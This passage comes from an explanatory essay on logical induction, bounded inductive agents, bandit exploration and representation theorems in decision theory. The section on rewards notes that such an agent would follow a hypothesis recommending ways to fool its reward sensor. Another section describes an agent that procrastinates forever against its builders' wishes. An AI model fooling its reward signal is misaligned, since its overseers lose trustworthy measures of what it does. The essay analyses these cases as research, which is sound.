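Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but doesn't give its location, so the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^−n on day n in any world. The firm's total gain therefore stays below 1, so it doesn't exploit the agent.

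### Getting ahead of the proofs

Almost every theorem about logical inductors rests on the same idea. If a program can efficiently describe a pattern that the prices keep violating, some trader can use that pattern to exploit the prices. The price of each sentence therefore converges, as in the earlier argument about endless swings, and the limiting prices are exactly coherent.

The more useful results concern what happens before the limit. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. For any single input, running the program proves it, though the run might take 2^n days for input n. The price on day n of the sentence "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 1 as n grows, even though the proof is far in the future. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" can each rise or fall as the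 agent discovers related facts, but their total also gets close to 1 and stays there.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with how G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before proving it. When no efficient method can predict which sentences in a series are true, their prices approach the frequency of true sentences in the series. For digits of π too remote to calculate in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1, which exact coherence ruled out.

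### Expectations of numbers nobody has computed

To give an agent values as well as beliefs, the theory needs expectations of quantities. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that the axioms prove to be true of exactly one number. "The 87,653rd digit of π, divided by 10" is an example. The definition fixes the number, but the agent may not have worked it out. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the agent's expectation on day n is

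E_n(X) = [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n−1)/n)] / n.

Suppose that on day 4 the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The expectation is 2.4/4 = 0.6.

In ordinary probability theory, the expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1 can be found by averaging the probabilities that X exceeds each level in that range, or by weighting each possible value by its probability and adding the results. The first method is safer for an agent that isn't yet coherent. An agent that hasn't realized that X has only one value might give a price of 0.9 both to "X is between 0.5 and 0.75" and to "X is between 0.75 and 1". Weighting the lower end of each range by its price would give 0.45 + 0.675 = 1.125, which is more than X can be. The first method avoids this because an average of prices always lies between 0 and 1.

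Three theorems show that these numbers behave like expectations. Each assumes that a program can list the variables efficiently. In all three, ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows.

The first is linearity. If the axioms prove that Z_n = a_n X_n + b_n Y_n for every n, and the numbers a_n and b_n stay within fixed bounds, then

a_n E_n(X_n) + b_n E_n(Y_n) ≈ E_n(Z_n).

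Let X_n and Y_n be the results of two slow simulations run on input n, and let Z_n be their average. The agent may estimate all three badly, but its estimate of the average will come to match the average of its estimates. This extends the rule about the two days of rain and the whole weekend to numbers that are already fixed but that nobody has calculated.

The agent's expectations also come to satisfy other provable relations between variables, without the agent having to find the proofs first. If X_n is never greater than Y_n in any consistent world, then E_n(X_n) can exceed E_n(Y_n) only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. The same holds for any inequality between bounded weighted sums of variables.

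The last theorem is the approximate martingale principle:

E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_f(n)(X_n)").

Here f(n) is a later day, such as 2n or 2^n, and the right-hand side is today's expectation of that day's expectation. A logical inductor therefore can't keep making low estimates for a series of variables while expecting to revise them upwards.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a softened version of van Fraassen's reflection principle. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that its price for a sentence will later be above p, its price under that supposition is at least about p. The exact principle would fail for a sentence that is true only if its own later price is below 0.5. An agent that supposes the later price will be 0.5 or more should give the sentence probability 0, because the sentence would then be false. The theorem avoids this problem by replacing the sharp cutoff at p with a condition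 that takes effect gradually as the later price rises past p.

### How quickly errors must shrink

A simplified market shows what approximate coherence permits. Each day the agent sells a new pair of tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1, and charges slightly less than 1 for the pair. A trader may buy one pair a day, and its profit on each pair equals the agent's pricing error.

If the error on day n is 1/n², the trader earns 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. This total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the agent can't be exploited even though it is wrong every day. If the error is 1/n, the trader earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit, so the agent fails the criterion. But exploitation in this sense need not be a practical danger, because the total grows extremely slowly. It is about 7.5 after a thousand days and 14.4 after a million, and it takes roughly 10⁴³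 days to reach 100.

Which pricing errors a trader can exploit without limit depends on how much it can buy. If it can buy n pairs on day n, errors of 1/n² also earn it 1/n that day, so its total profit is again unlimited. Logical induction allows traders to place such growing orders. The orders carry no risk if, when they are placed, exactly one ticket in each pair pays in every plausible world, so the agent's pricing errors on such pairs have to be far smaller than 1/n².

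The opposite happens when the proof that one ticket pays comes late. Until then there are plausible worlds in which both tickets are worthless, so a trader must limit the number of unsettled pairs it holds to keep its possible losses bounded. Suppose it holds one pair at a time, and the proof for the pair sold on day n arrives on day 2^n. It can buy on days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. If the error on day n is 1/n, its total profit is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which stays below 1.82. If the error were always 0.01, it would earn 0.01 on every purchase, and its total profit would grow without limit. The error must therefore go to zero, but it can do so very slowly, and the theorems above give no rate.

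Rounding adds a harmless error to expectations. If X is 0.6 and the agent knows this on day 4, it prices "X > 0", "X > 1/4" and "X > 1/2" at 1 and "X > 3/4" at 0, so its expectation is 0.75. On day n the error is less than 1/n. No trader can profit from it, because traders buy shares in sentences, not in the expectation itself.

### From expectations to desirabilities

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* proposes replacing the utility function with a logically uncertain variable, and leaves open how to set this up. A simple way is to let a variable U, between 0 and 1, stand for how good things are, and to define the desirability of an event E on day n as

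V_n(E) = E_n(U and E) / P_n(E).

"U and E" is the variable that equals U if E is true and 0 if E is false. Its expectation corresponds to Bolker's N, the product of probability and desirability. Suppose that on day 4 the price of E is 0.4, and the prices of "E is true and U exceeds t" are 0.4, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.12 for t = 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The expectation of "U and E" is the average of these four prices, 1.12/4 = 0.28. Dividing it by the price of E gives the desirability of E, 0.28/0.4 = 0.7.

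If E splits into two parts that can't both be true, we can prove from the axioms that "U and E" is the sum of the corresponding variables for the parts. By linearity, the agent's expectations for the parts come to add up to its expectation for the whole. Its prices for the parts likewise come to add up to its price for E, so Jeffrey's averaging formula holds approximately, provided the price of E doesn't approach zero.

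That proviso matters because dividing by a small probability magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 in the expectation of "U and E" changes the desirability by 0.025 if E has probability 0.4. If E has probability 0.01, the same error changes the desirability by 1, the whole length of the scale. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example for probabilities. On day 17 an agent might assign a probability of 0.12 to "φ and ψ" but 0.01 to ψ, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200 percent. They cap such ratios at 1.

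The problem is temporary for any fixed event that the axioms don't refute. The event's price converges to a value above zero, and the agent's prices conditional on the event form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus the event, so the event's desirability also converges. This isn't guaranteed for a sequence of events whose prices approach zero.

### A defined U and a bare symbol

U could have an explicit definition, such as "1 if this machine ever presses the button, and 0 if it never does". The axioms prove that U has exactly one of these values, though they may not prove which, so U has a value in every consistent world. The agent's limiting prices form a probability distribution over the consistent worlds, and its limiting expectation is the average of U across them. A U defined this way is therefore a utility function in the standard sense.

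Demski writes that there is no longer any need for a function, and this is right about what the agent has to calculate. The agent assigns prices to sentences about U without ever scoring a world, and U can be uncomputable. On any given day, its prices may also be too inconsistent for any probability distribution and utility function to reproduce exactly. But the proposal gives up only two of the three tenets of reductive utility, that worlds are physical configurations and that utility is computable. It keeps the third, that some function on worlds represents the agent's preferences.

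The alternative is to add a new symbol u to the language, whose only axiom is that u is a number between 0 and 1. The formula "x = u" is true of exactly one number, so it qualifies as a logically uncertain variable. The axiom doesn't specify what makes u high or low, so that information has to come from outside. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the list of proved sentences could also include observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image. It could include feedback from a person too, such as "if the agent presses the button, u is greater than 0.8". The agent would extend patterns in the feedback to new cases, as it does with patterns in theorems.

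One can still call this u a utility function, since every world settles whether u is greater than 1/2, greater than 3/4 and so on. But the function only returns a number that is already part of the world's description. Two worlds can agree on every other sentence and differ about u, so the agent can know every physical fact and remain uncertain about what is good. Reductive utility doesn't allow this. This version relies on the expectations alone, which makes it a much clearer departure from the standard theory.

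It also has drawbacks. If the feedback leaves a sentence about u undecided, the criterion keeps the sentence's limiting price away from 0 and 1 but doesn't determine it. In the algorithm, that price depends on things like the order in which the traders are listed. Two agents could receive identical feedback forever and still value the same event differently, and no efficient trader could exploit either of them.

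The agent must also treat feedback on the list as certain, because a sentence on the list rules out every world in which it is false. If a person rates something wrongly, the agent treats the mistake as if it had been proven. One could instead list only what the person said, as in "the person rated this 0.8", and let the agent work out how ratings relate to u. But then nothing on the list mentions u, so what the agent concludes about the relation depends entirely on its initial assumptions. Logical induction in this form still requires agents to be certain of their evidence, which radical probabilism was meant to avoid.

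### Range, speed and cost

The theory covers only variables with known upper and lower limits. A variable that ranges from −10 to 10 qualifies, because the agent can rescale it to the range 0 to 1. The theory does not cover the St. Petersburg game, whose prizes have no upper limit.

There is also no useful guarantee of speed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take any provable sentence and any level below 1, such as 0.99, and calculate a day after which the sentence's price will stay above that level. With such a program, one could find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price. If the sentence is provable, the search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles somewhere below 1, so eventually the price is below some level after the day when a provable sentence's price would have passed that level for good. This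 method would always give an answer, but logicians have shown that no such method exists for axioms that can describe computer programs.

The algorithm is far too slow for practical use because it works through ever more programs and finds each day's prices by trial and error. It also can't focus on the questions that matter for a decision. Its designers present it as a theoretical ideal, like Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and is itself uncomputable. Practical methods that combine forecasts from many predictors work in a similar way, and the designers hope that logical induction will lead to useful methods too.

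The theorems meet part of Kosoy's demand for a complete theory of how an agent values events, since they specify how expectations must fit together and change. But they describe long-run behaviour, so an agent could satisfy all of them even if its expectations were nonsense for the first billion days.

### Waiting forever

Some questions stay open however long the agent thinks. If a program never halts but the axioms can't prove this, the agent's probability that the program halts settles above zero. However, the probability it assigns on day n to the program halting within 2^n steps approaches zero as n grows, and the same is true for any other computable time limit. The agent may thus remain fairly confident that the program will halt while becoming almost certain that it won't halt within any such limit.

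Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable process can approach beliefs that are coherent even in a weak sense while also giving every undecided sentence some chance of being true and becoming certain of every general claim whose instances all turn out true. It is therefore too much to ask that the agent become certain that the program never halts because it sees the program still running after one step, two steps and so on.

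In Kosoy's example, a random program presses a button if it halts, and a logical inductor's estimate of the button's value is too optimistic even in the limit. The chance of a press is Ω. For any fraction below Ω, one can prove that Ω exceeds it by running enough programs, so the price of that claim approaches 1. For fractions slightly above Ω, the axioms can't refute the claim that Ω exceeds them, because otherwise one could calculate Ω. The prices of those claims therefore stay above zero. The inductor's expectation for Ω averages all these prices, so it settles above the true value.

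The same kind of optimism can make an agent procrastinate. Suppose pressing a button is worth 0.6 before a certain program halts and 1 afterward, and never pressing it is worth 0. The program never halts, but the axioms can't prove this, and the agent's probability that it halts settles at 0.7. Each day, waiting seems worth about 0.7 and pressing only 0.6, so the agent waits forever and gets 0.

No efficient trader can exploit this agent. A trader who bets that the program won't halt never collects, because no proof of this ever arrives. The axioms can't rule out worlds where the program halts, though in those worlds it halts only after a nonstandard number of steps. Demski accepts that an agent can procrastinate in this way after examining its own decisions as well as it can. He calls this a possible alignment problem, because the agent's builders might strongly object to its behaviour,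 and he leaves open what feedback would correct it.

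## From estimated values to choices

A logical inductor can estimate how good things will be if it takes each available act. Jeffrey's rule then recommends the act with the highest estimate. But an agent that follows this rule can pass up a better option forever, because its estimates for acts it doesn't take may never improve.

### An option the agent never tries

Suppose an agent opens one of two drawers every day. The left drawer always contains 0.5 and the right drawer always contains 1, but the agent doesn't know this at the start. It assigns a probability of only 0.001 to opening the right drawer. The correct expectation for "U and right" is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, but suppose the agent's expectation is 0.0002. The error is less than a thousandth, yet dividing 0.0002 by the probability of 0.001 gives the right drawer a desirability of 0.2 instead of 1. The agent therefore opens the left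 drawer, finds the 0.5 it expected and learns nothing about the right one.

Traders can't correct the estimate either. A well-informed trader could pay 0.2 for an underpriced contract that pays out the contents of the right drawer, with a full refund if the agent opens the left one. But the agent opens the left drawer every day, so the trader always gets its money back and never makes a profit. A trader who used such contracts to keep the estimate low would also lose nothing. The agent can therefore satisfy the logical induction criterion while giving up 0.5 every day.

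Exact coherence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a second agent is exactly coherent and knows that the left drawer contains 0.5. It thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the right drawer always contains 1 and a 0.6 chance that it is always empty. The right drawer's desirability is 0.4, so an agent that considers only today's reward never opens it. Opening it once would lower the agent's expected reward that day by 0.1, but would have a 0.4 chance of earning the agent an extra 0.5 on every later day.

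Computer scientists study such choices as "multi-armed bandit" problems, named after slot machines. A greedy learner always plays the machine with the best average so far. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes a classic way this fails. Suppose the learner tries each of two machines once, and the better one pays 0 while the worse one pays 1. The learner then plays the worse machine forever, because its average stays above 0. If the machines pay 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and otherwise pay 0, the chance of this start is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

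For problems with finitely many possible reward patterns, Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy learner can get stuck exactly when the true pattern has a "decoy". A decoy is another possible pattern whose best option pays the same under both patterns but is worse than the true best option. If the drawers really contain 0.5 and 1, the pattern "0.5 and 0.2" is a decoy, since an agent that believes it will open the left drawer and never see anything to contradict it. If the agent knows that the drawers contain 1.5 between them, this decoy is impossible, because the agent can work out what the right drawer contains from what it finds in the left. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a positive chance of such failures as typical when nothing known in advance connects the options.

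The usual remedy is to try every option occasionally at random. This works for the drawers, but it can mislead an agent whose surroundings respond to predictions of what it will do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example that fits the drawers well. Let p be the probability that the agent opens the left drawer. Someone who knows p puts 0.25 + 0.5p in the left drawer and 0.25 + 0.75p in the right one. An agent that always opens the left drawer gets 0.75 a day, and one that always opens the right drawer gets 0.25. But on any day the right drawer contains at least as much as the left one, so random trials steer the agent towards the worse policy.

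Much of the bandit literature studies how to minimize regret, the gap between what a learner earned and what the best alternative would have earned if the drawers' contents had stayed the same. In this example, always opening the right drawer earns the least even though it has no regret. Oesterheld and his co-authors therefore define rationality using only the rewards the agent actually receives.

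### Two requirements

The theory describes an agent that faces a long series of decisions. On each day t, it sees a finite list of options, picks one and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. It also gives an estimate e_t of that reward. The theory doesn't assume there is a fact about what reward the other options would have given.

A hypothesis is a program that, like the agent, picks an option and gives an estimate every day. Its choice is a recommendation to the agent, and its estimate is a promise. What counts as rational depends on which hypotheses the agent considers, for example all programs that run within a certain time limit.

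The first requirement is that the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. For any margin above zero, however small, there must be a day after which the average

[(e_1 − r_1) + (e_2 − r_2) + … + (e_T − r_T)] / T

stays below that margin.

The second requirement, called coverage, applies only to hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days. The agent must have evidence against each such hypothesis, which it gets by testing the hypothesis, that is, by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of the reward minus the promise over all its tests. On the days when the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, this record must fall towards minus infinity.

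An agent that satisfies both requirements is a boundedly rational inductive agent. Each requirement is trivial on its own, because an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and no hypothesis can promise more than the estimates of an agent that always estimates 1. Satisfying both is demanding because, if following a hypothesis yields the rewards it promises, the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as those promises, and the agent must then earn rewards as high as its estimates.

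Oesterheld and colleagues explain why the agent can't drop the promises and just follow whichever hypothesis has earned the highest average reward. Suppose the two options pay 0.2 and 0.4 on poor days, and 0.6 and 0.9 on rich days. One hypothesis always recommends the better option, but the agent tests it only on poor days, so it averages 0.4. Another recommends the worse option on rich days, when the agent happens to test it, and averages 0.6. Promises correct for this because the first hypothesis can promise 0.4 on poor days and 0.9 on rich ones. Since it never breaks a promise, the agent can't keep rejecting it.

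### An auction among hypotheses

An agent can satisfy both requirements by holding an auction every day. Each hypothesis has a balance of play money and bids the smaller of that balance and the reward it predicts. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a daily allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit.

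Suppose there are two hypotheses about the drawers. "Left" recommends the left drawer and promises 0.5, and "Right" recommends the right drawer and promises 0.9. Each starts with a balance of 1 and gets an allowance of 0.1/n on day n. If the right drawer contains 1, Right wins the first auction, pays 0.9 and receives 1. Its balance grows, it wins every later auction, and the agent always opens the better drawer.

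If the right drawer contains only 0.2, the auctions go like this:

| Day | Right's balance | Winning bid | Drawer opened | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | right | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | left | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | left | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | left | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | right | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.50 | left | 0.5 |

Right loses 0.70 on day 1 and can't outbid Left again until its allowance has raised its balance above 0.5. It next wins on day 92 and then around day 1,840, and each later wait is about twenty times as long as the last. The agent therefore opens the worse drawer infinitely often, but the share of days on which it does so shrinks to zero. Each test lowers Right's record by 0.7, so the record falls without limit, as coverage requires. Over the first 100 days, the agent overestimates its reward by an average of 0.013.

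The general proof uses the same bookkeeping. Hypotheses start with a balance of zero and join the auction one at a time, and hypothesis number i can receive an allowance of 1/(n × i²) on day n. No hypothesis bids more than it has, so no balance falls below zero, and the winners' total losses can't exceed the total allowance. The allowances on day n add up to at most 1.65/n, so the average overestimate goes to zero. A hypothesis can promise more than the winning bid only if its balance is less than its promise. If this keeps happening even though its allowances add up to infinity, the hypothesis must have lost an unlimited amount in tests.

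This agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, because it only has to run them and find the highest bid. A logical inductor, by contrast, has to search for a whole set of prices at which its traders can't profit. But the agent can't be as fast as its hypotheses. If it were, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis and would therefore violate coverage.

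However, the auction can take extremely long to find a good hypothesis. With the allowances above, hypothesis number 1,000 takes about 10^217,000 days to accumulate 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfies the proof's conditions and shortens this to about 62 billion days, but the agent then spends more of its time on bad hypotheses.

### What the agent learns

The simplest theorem concerns guaranteed payoffs. Suppose that on every day t some option is certain to pay at least L_t, and that an efficient program can identify the option and calculate L_t. Then the agent's average reward is, in the limit, at least the average of L_t. The proof considers a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L_t. Because the option always pays at least L_t, the hypothesis's record never falls below zero, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some day on, the agent's estimates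 are therefore at least L_t. Since the agent doesn't overestimate on average in the limit, its average reward must also be at least the average of L_t in the limit.

An agent that chooses by estimated values can handle some decisions that a perfectly informed agent can't settle. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew it would take the first option would switch to the second, and an agent that knew it would take the second would switch to the first. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 nearly every day. When someone fills the drawers based on a prediction of the agent's choice, an agent that doesn't randomize also learns to open the left one, because doing so always pays 0.75. Evidential decision theory recommends the same choice.

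Similar theorems cover lotteries. If an option's payoffs are independent random draws, and an efficient program can calculate their means, then in the limit the agent's average reward is almost surely at least the average of those means. The proof uses a hypothesis whose estimate is slightly below the mean. Its record rises in the long run, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

The result also holds for payoffs that are fixed but unpredictable, such as remote binary digits of π. Unpredictable here means that no program within a given time limit can pick out in advance an infinite set of days on which the average payoff differs from the stated mean. The agent must also run within that limit, because otherwise it might test the hypothesis only on days when the digit is 0. Suppose the agent chooses each day between a new remote digit of π and a sure payment that alternates between 0.3 and 0.7.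 If the digits are unpredictable in this sense, the agent's average reward approaches at least (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6, which it can get by taking the digit when the sure payment is 0.3 and the sure payment when it is 0.7.

The guarantee about sure payoffs protects the agent from repeated Dutch books, because if it can always refuse a bet, its average reward must eventually be at least the reward for refusing. But the guarantee doesn't make the agent's estimates coherent. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld considers an agent that must name a price every day for a ticket on a coin toss. It would name one half on nearly all days, but it would also name every other price infinitely often, because it has to test the hypotheses that recommend them.

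A logical inductor avoids this problem. It can give an untested trader a tiny budget and see how its bets turn out, much as one can check a forecaster's predictions without acting on them. But someone who never follows the advice to exercise more won't find out whether it was good. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their requirements could also guarantee the kind of coherence logical inductors have. As it stands, their agent needs neither a utility function nor probabilities, and it only has to estimate the value of the option it takes.

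### Two agents in a game

When two such agents play a game repeatedly, each one's reward depends on what the other does. In Broome's example of the twins, each gets 5 if both act nice and 1 if both act nasty. If only one acts nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. (Dividing by 7 puts these rewards between 0 and 1.) Each twin can guarantee a reward of at least 1 by acting nasty.

According to the folk theorem of Oesterheld and his co-authors, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more, on average, than each could guarantee with a single fixed action, there are two agents that satisfy the requirements and whose play settles arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, each agent always averages at least the amount it could guarantee, provided it considers certain very simple hypotheses. The twins can therefore learn to act nice, even though each considers only today's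 reward. They can also settle into a pattern in which one twin always acts nice and the other does so only every second day, which gives them average rewards of 2.5 and 6, respectively.

Suppose both twins act nice almost every day and estimate a reward of 4. A hypothesis that recommends acting nasty and estimates a reward of 6 would be right on an ordinary day. But the agents are built so that one twin tests such hypotheses only on rare days when the other acts nasty too. The reward is then 1 instead of 6, so the hypothesis's record falls by 5 with every test.

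These tests are rigged, and the theorem shows only that agents like this exist. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that an agent playing against an exact copy of itself would learn to cooperate, because the two always do the same thing. But in his experiments with simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to act nasty, and he is unsure whether cooperation can arise without fine-tuning. Agents that meet the requirements can therefore cooperate, but we can't infer from the requirements that they will.

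### Rewards and plans

The theory takes the rewards as given. An agent that uses it will pursue whatever number arrives after each choice, even if it comes from a faulty sensor. If a hypothesis recommends a way to fool the sensor, the promised rewards arrive, and the agent has to take the hypothesis seriously.

An agent doesn't always see its rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the standard theory of learning from rewards assumes it does, and studies cases where the agent sees them only under certain conditions, such as in places with measuring instruments. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) uses the rewards an agent has seen to estimate the ones it can't see, but calls a problem "hopeless" if the agent never sees any. An agent estimating how good it is that an insect colony is thriving may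 never see any. It can still have coherent expectations about the answer, but without rewards it can't calculate any hypothesis's record.

The requirements also don't account for a choice's effect on later rewards. If a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards for the next thousand days, then under these requirements the agent should still take it. Oesterheld suggests also paying the winner of each auction a share of later rewards, with smaller shares for more distant ones. But he points out that a poor hypothesis might win a later auction and ruin a plan, so the hypothesis behind the plan would have to bid less from the start.

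Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose an auction in which each winner pays the previous one for the right to act next and collect the reward. A bidder can then profit by leaving things in a state that others will pay for. This works well if later bids reflect what the state is worth, but a lack of competition can keep those bids too low. Suppose a plan will be worth either 15 or 5 after a coin toss, for an average of 10. If a lone rival buys the plan for 11 whenever it turns out to be worth 15, and nobody pays more than 5 otherwise, the bidder who started it gets only 8 on average and won't offer more than that. The agent may then choose an alternative worth 9. With enough competition, the price after a lucky toss would approach 15.

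### Choices that can't be repeated

All the guarantees concern averages over an endless series of decisions. Oesterheld and his co-authors accept that no theory can determine the odds at which an agent should bet on a single unproved conjecture.

The same limitation is more serious when a mistake is permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever. The agent can't tell which is which, so no method of learning can guarantee a good result. An agent that ends up in Hell can still be a boundedly rational inductive agent, because its estimates will come to match the low rewards, and no hypothesis can do better with the options that remain.

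Coverage can even force an agent to make such mistakes. Suppose one option on every day's list would destroy the agent, and a hypothesis always recommends it and promises 1. As long as the agent's own estimates stay below 1, it must eventually test this hypothesis. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a similar result for agents that are guaranteed to learn the best behaviour in any environment. These agents have to try everything infinitely often, so they eventually either destroy themselves or lose the ability to do so. In the real world, losing that ability would mean losing many others too.

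Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They assume that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Under this and some standard assumptions, they prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and that the share of decisions where it asks for help goes to zero. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. That only helps where doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

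## What representation theorems show about an agent

The agents in the last two sections store their prices and estimates, so anyone who can inspect their memory can find out what they expect. A representation theorem proves only that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, one can describe the agent as maximizing an expected value. It doesn't show what happens inside the agent.

Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher, treats the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so recording an agent's choice in each pair takes 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. Once the agent also chooses between lotteries over those outcomes, there are infinitely many pairs. But if its preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms, one number per outcome is enough to determine its preference in every pair.

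On this view, "maximize expected utility" is odd advice, because an agent that obeys the axioms already does so and one that breaks them has no utility function to maximize. The philosopher James Dreier therefore recommends focusing on the axioms instead.

Representation theorems do not show that an agent calculates with a utility function, that no other description fits its preferences, or that any intelligent agent must obey the axioms, though people often read these claims into them.

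### Numbers that fit and beliefs in the head

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one. Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as an expected utility maximizer. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, a theorem like Savage's still yields his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

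Ruling out such a mind requires an assumption about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, which the theorem doesn't supply. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is unjustified if it is an empirical claim and uninteresting if it isn't. As an empirical claim, it would make preferences alone determine what people believe and want. But emotions can interfere with how beliefs affect action. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off their desk. People also give in to temptations that they know are bad for them, which expected utility maximizers wouldn't do. If one instead defines "belief" as whatever number the theorem assigns, the theorem shows nothing about beliefs in the ordinary sense.

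Someone who only wants to predict Holmes can ignore most of this, because the old numbers still predict his choices. This is the as-if reading. Levine finds a similar approach increasingly useful for AI agents. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having beliefs and goals in order to predict it. For example, when an AI agent books the wrong flight, its operator asks what it was trying to do. The as-if reading seems safe as long as the preferences stay fixed. If Holmes's new desires began to affect his choices, the old numbers would stop predicting them without warning, but someone who knew his state of mind could have anticipated the change.

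### Rival descriptions of the same preferences

Representation theorems usually come with a uniqueness result, which assumes a particular way of combining beliefs with desires. The philosopher Lyle Zynda argues in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that without this assumption, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

The walker with the umbrella gave rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.4. Multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1 gives degrees of belief that run from 1 to 10, with 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for no rain. These add up to 11, although the certain event gets only 10. Suppose the walker subtracts 1 from each degree of belief, divides by 9, and weights the utilities by the results. Leaving the umbrella at home is then worth (5.4/9) × 0 + (3.6/9) × 10 = 4, and taking it is worth 5, just as before. A walker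 who reasons this way makes the same choices as one who uses probabilities.

A realist about degrees of belief can reply that both walkers have the same beliefs on different scales, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Edward Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* distinguishes numerical, scalar and structural forms of realism and develops the structural one in response to alternatives of this kind. The reply works in the walker example because a single rule converts every number. But it means that preferences alone can't show that beliefs must follow the usual laws of probability, since those laws depend partly on the choice of scale. It also doesn't cover Bolker's alternative representations, which can reverse the order of two probabilities.

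Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world-model with a goal, so an observer who sees only behaviour cannot tell which pairing the agent has. If the observer already knows the goal, and the agent performs well under many different interventions, a theorem by Richens and Everitt shows how to recover the agent's world-model.

For example, suppose an agent chooses between two treatments. It knows that the standard treatment cures 30 percent of patients and that a new one works only for patients with a hidden trait. An experimenter gradually raises the share of patients with the trait, and the agent switches to the new treatment when the share reaches one half. If the agent cares only about cures, it must think the new treatment cures 60 percent of patients with the trait, because half of 60 is 30. But if the standard treatment has side effects that make its cures worth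 half as much to the agent, the same switch implies that it thinks the new treatment cures only 30 percent of them. Even when the goal is known, the theorem doesn't establish that the agent stores the model.

### From intelligence to coherence

A representation theorem covers only agents that obey its axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that people cite such theorems to show that agents that violate the axioms are liable to pursue dominated strategies, which the theorems don't state. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Money-pump arguments try to establish the missing claim about agents that violate the axioms.

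Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, argued that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent, because whatever process improves an agent tends to remove behaviour that causes clear losses, and because people shouldn't expect to spot mistakes that a much smarter agent has missed. This is an argument about how powerful agents come to exist. Yudkowsky gave a 75 percent chance to one of its premises, that any agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimization.

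### A robot that only twitches

Shah accepts that a superintelligent agent will look like an expected utility maximizer, but he thinks we learn almost nothing from this because everything else looks like one too. For any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for every possible history, we can define a utility function that awards 1 point at each step where the agent follows the policy and 0 otherwise. Over 100 steps, the policy scores 100 points and every other course of action scores less.

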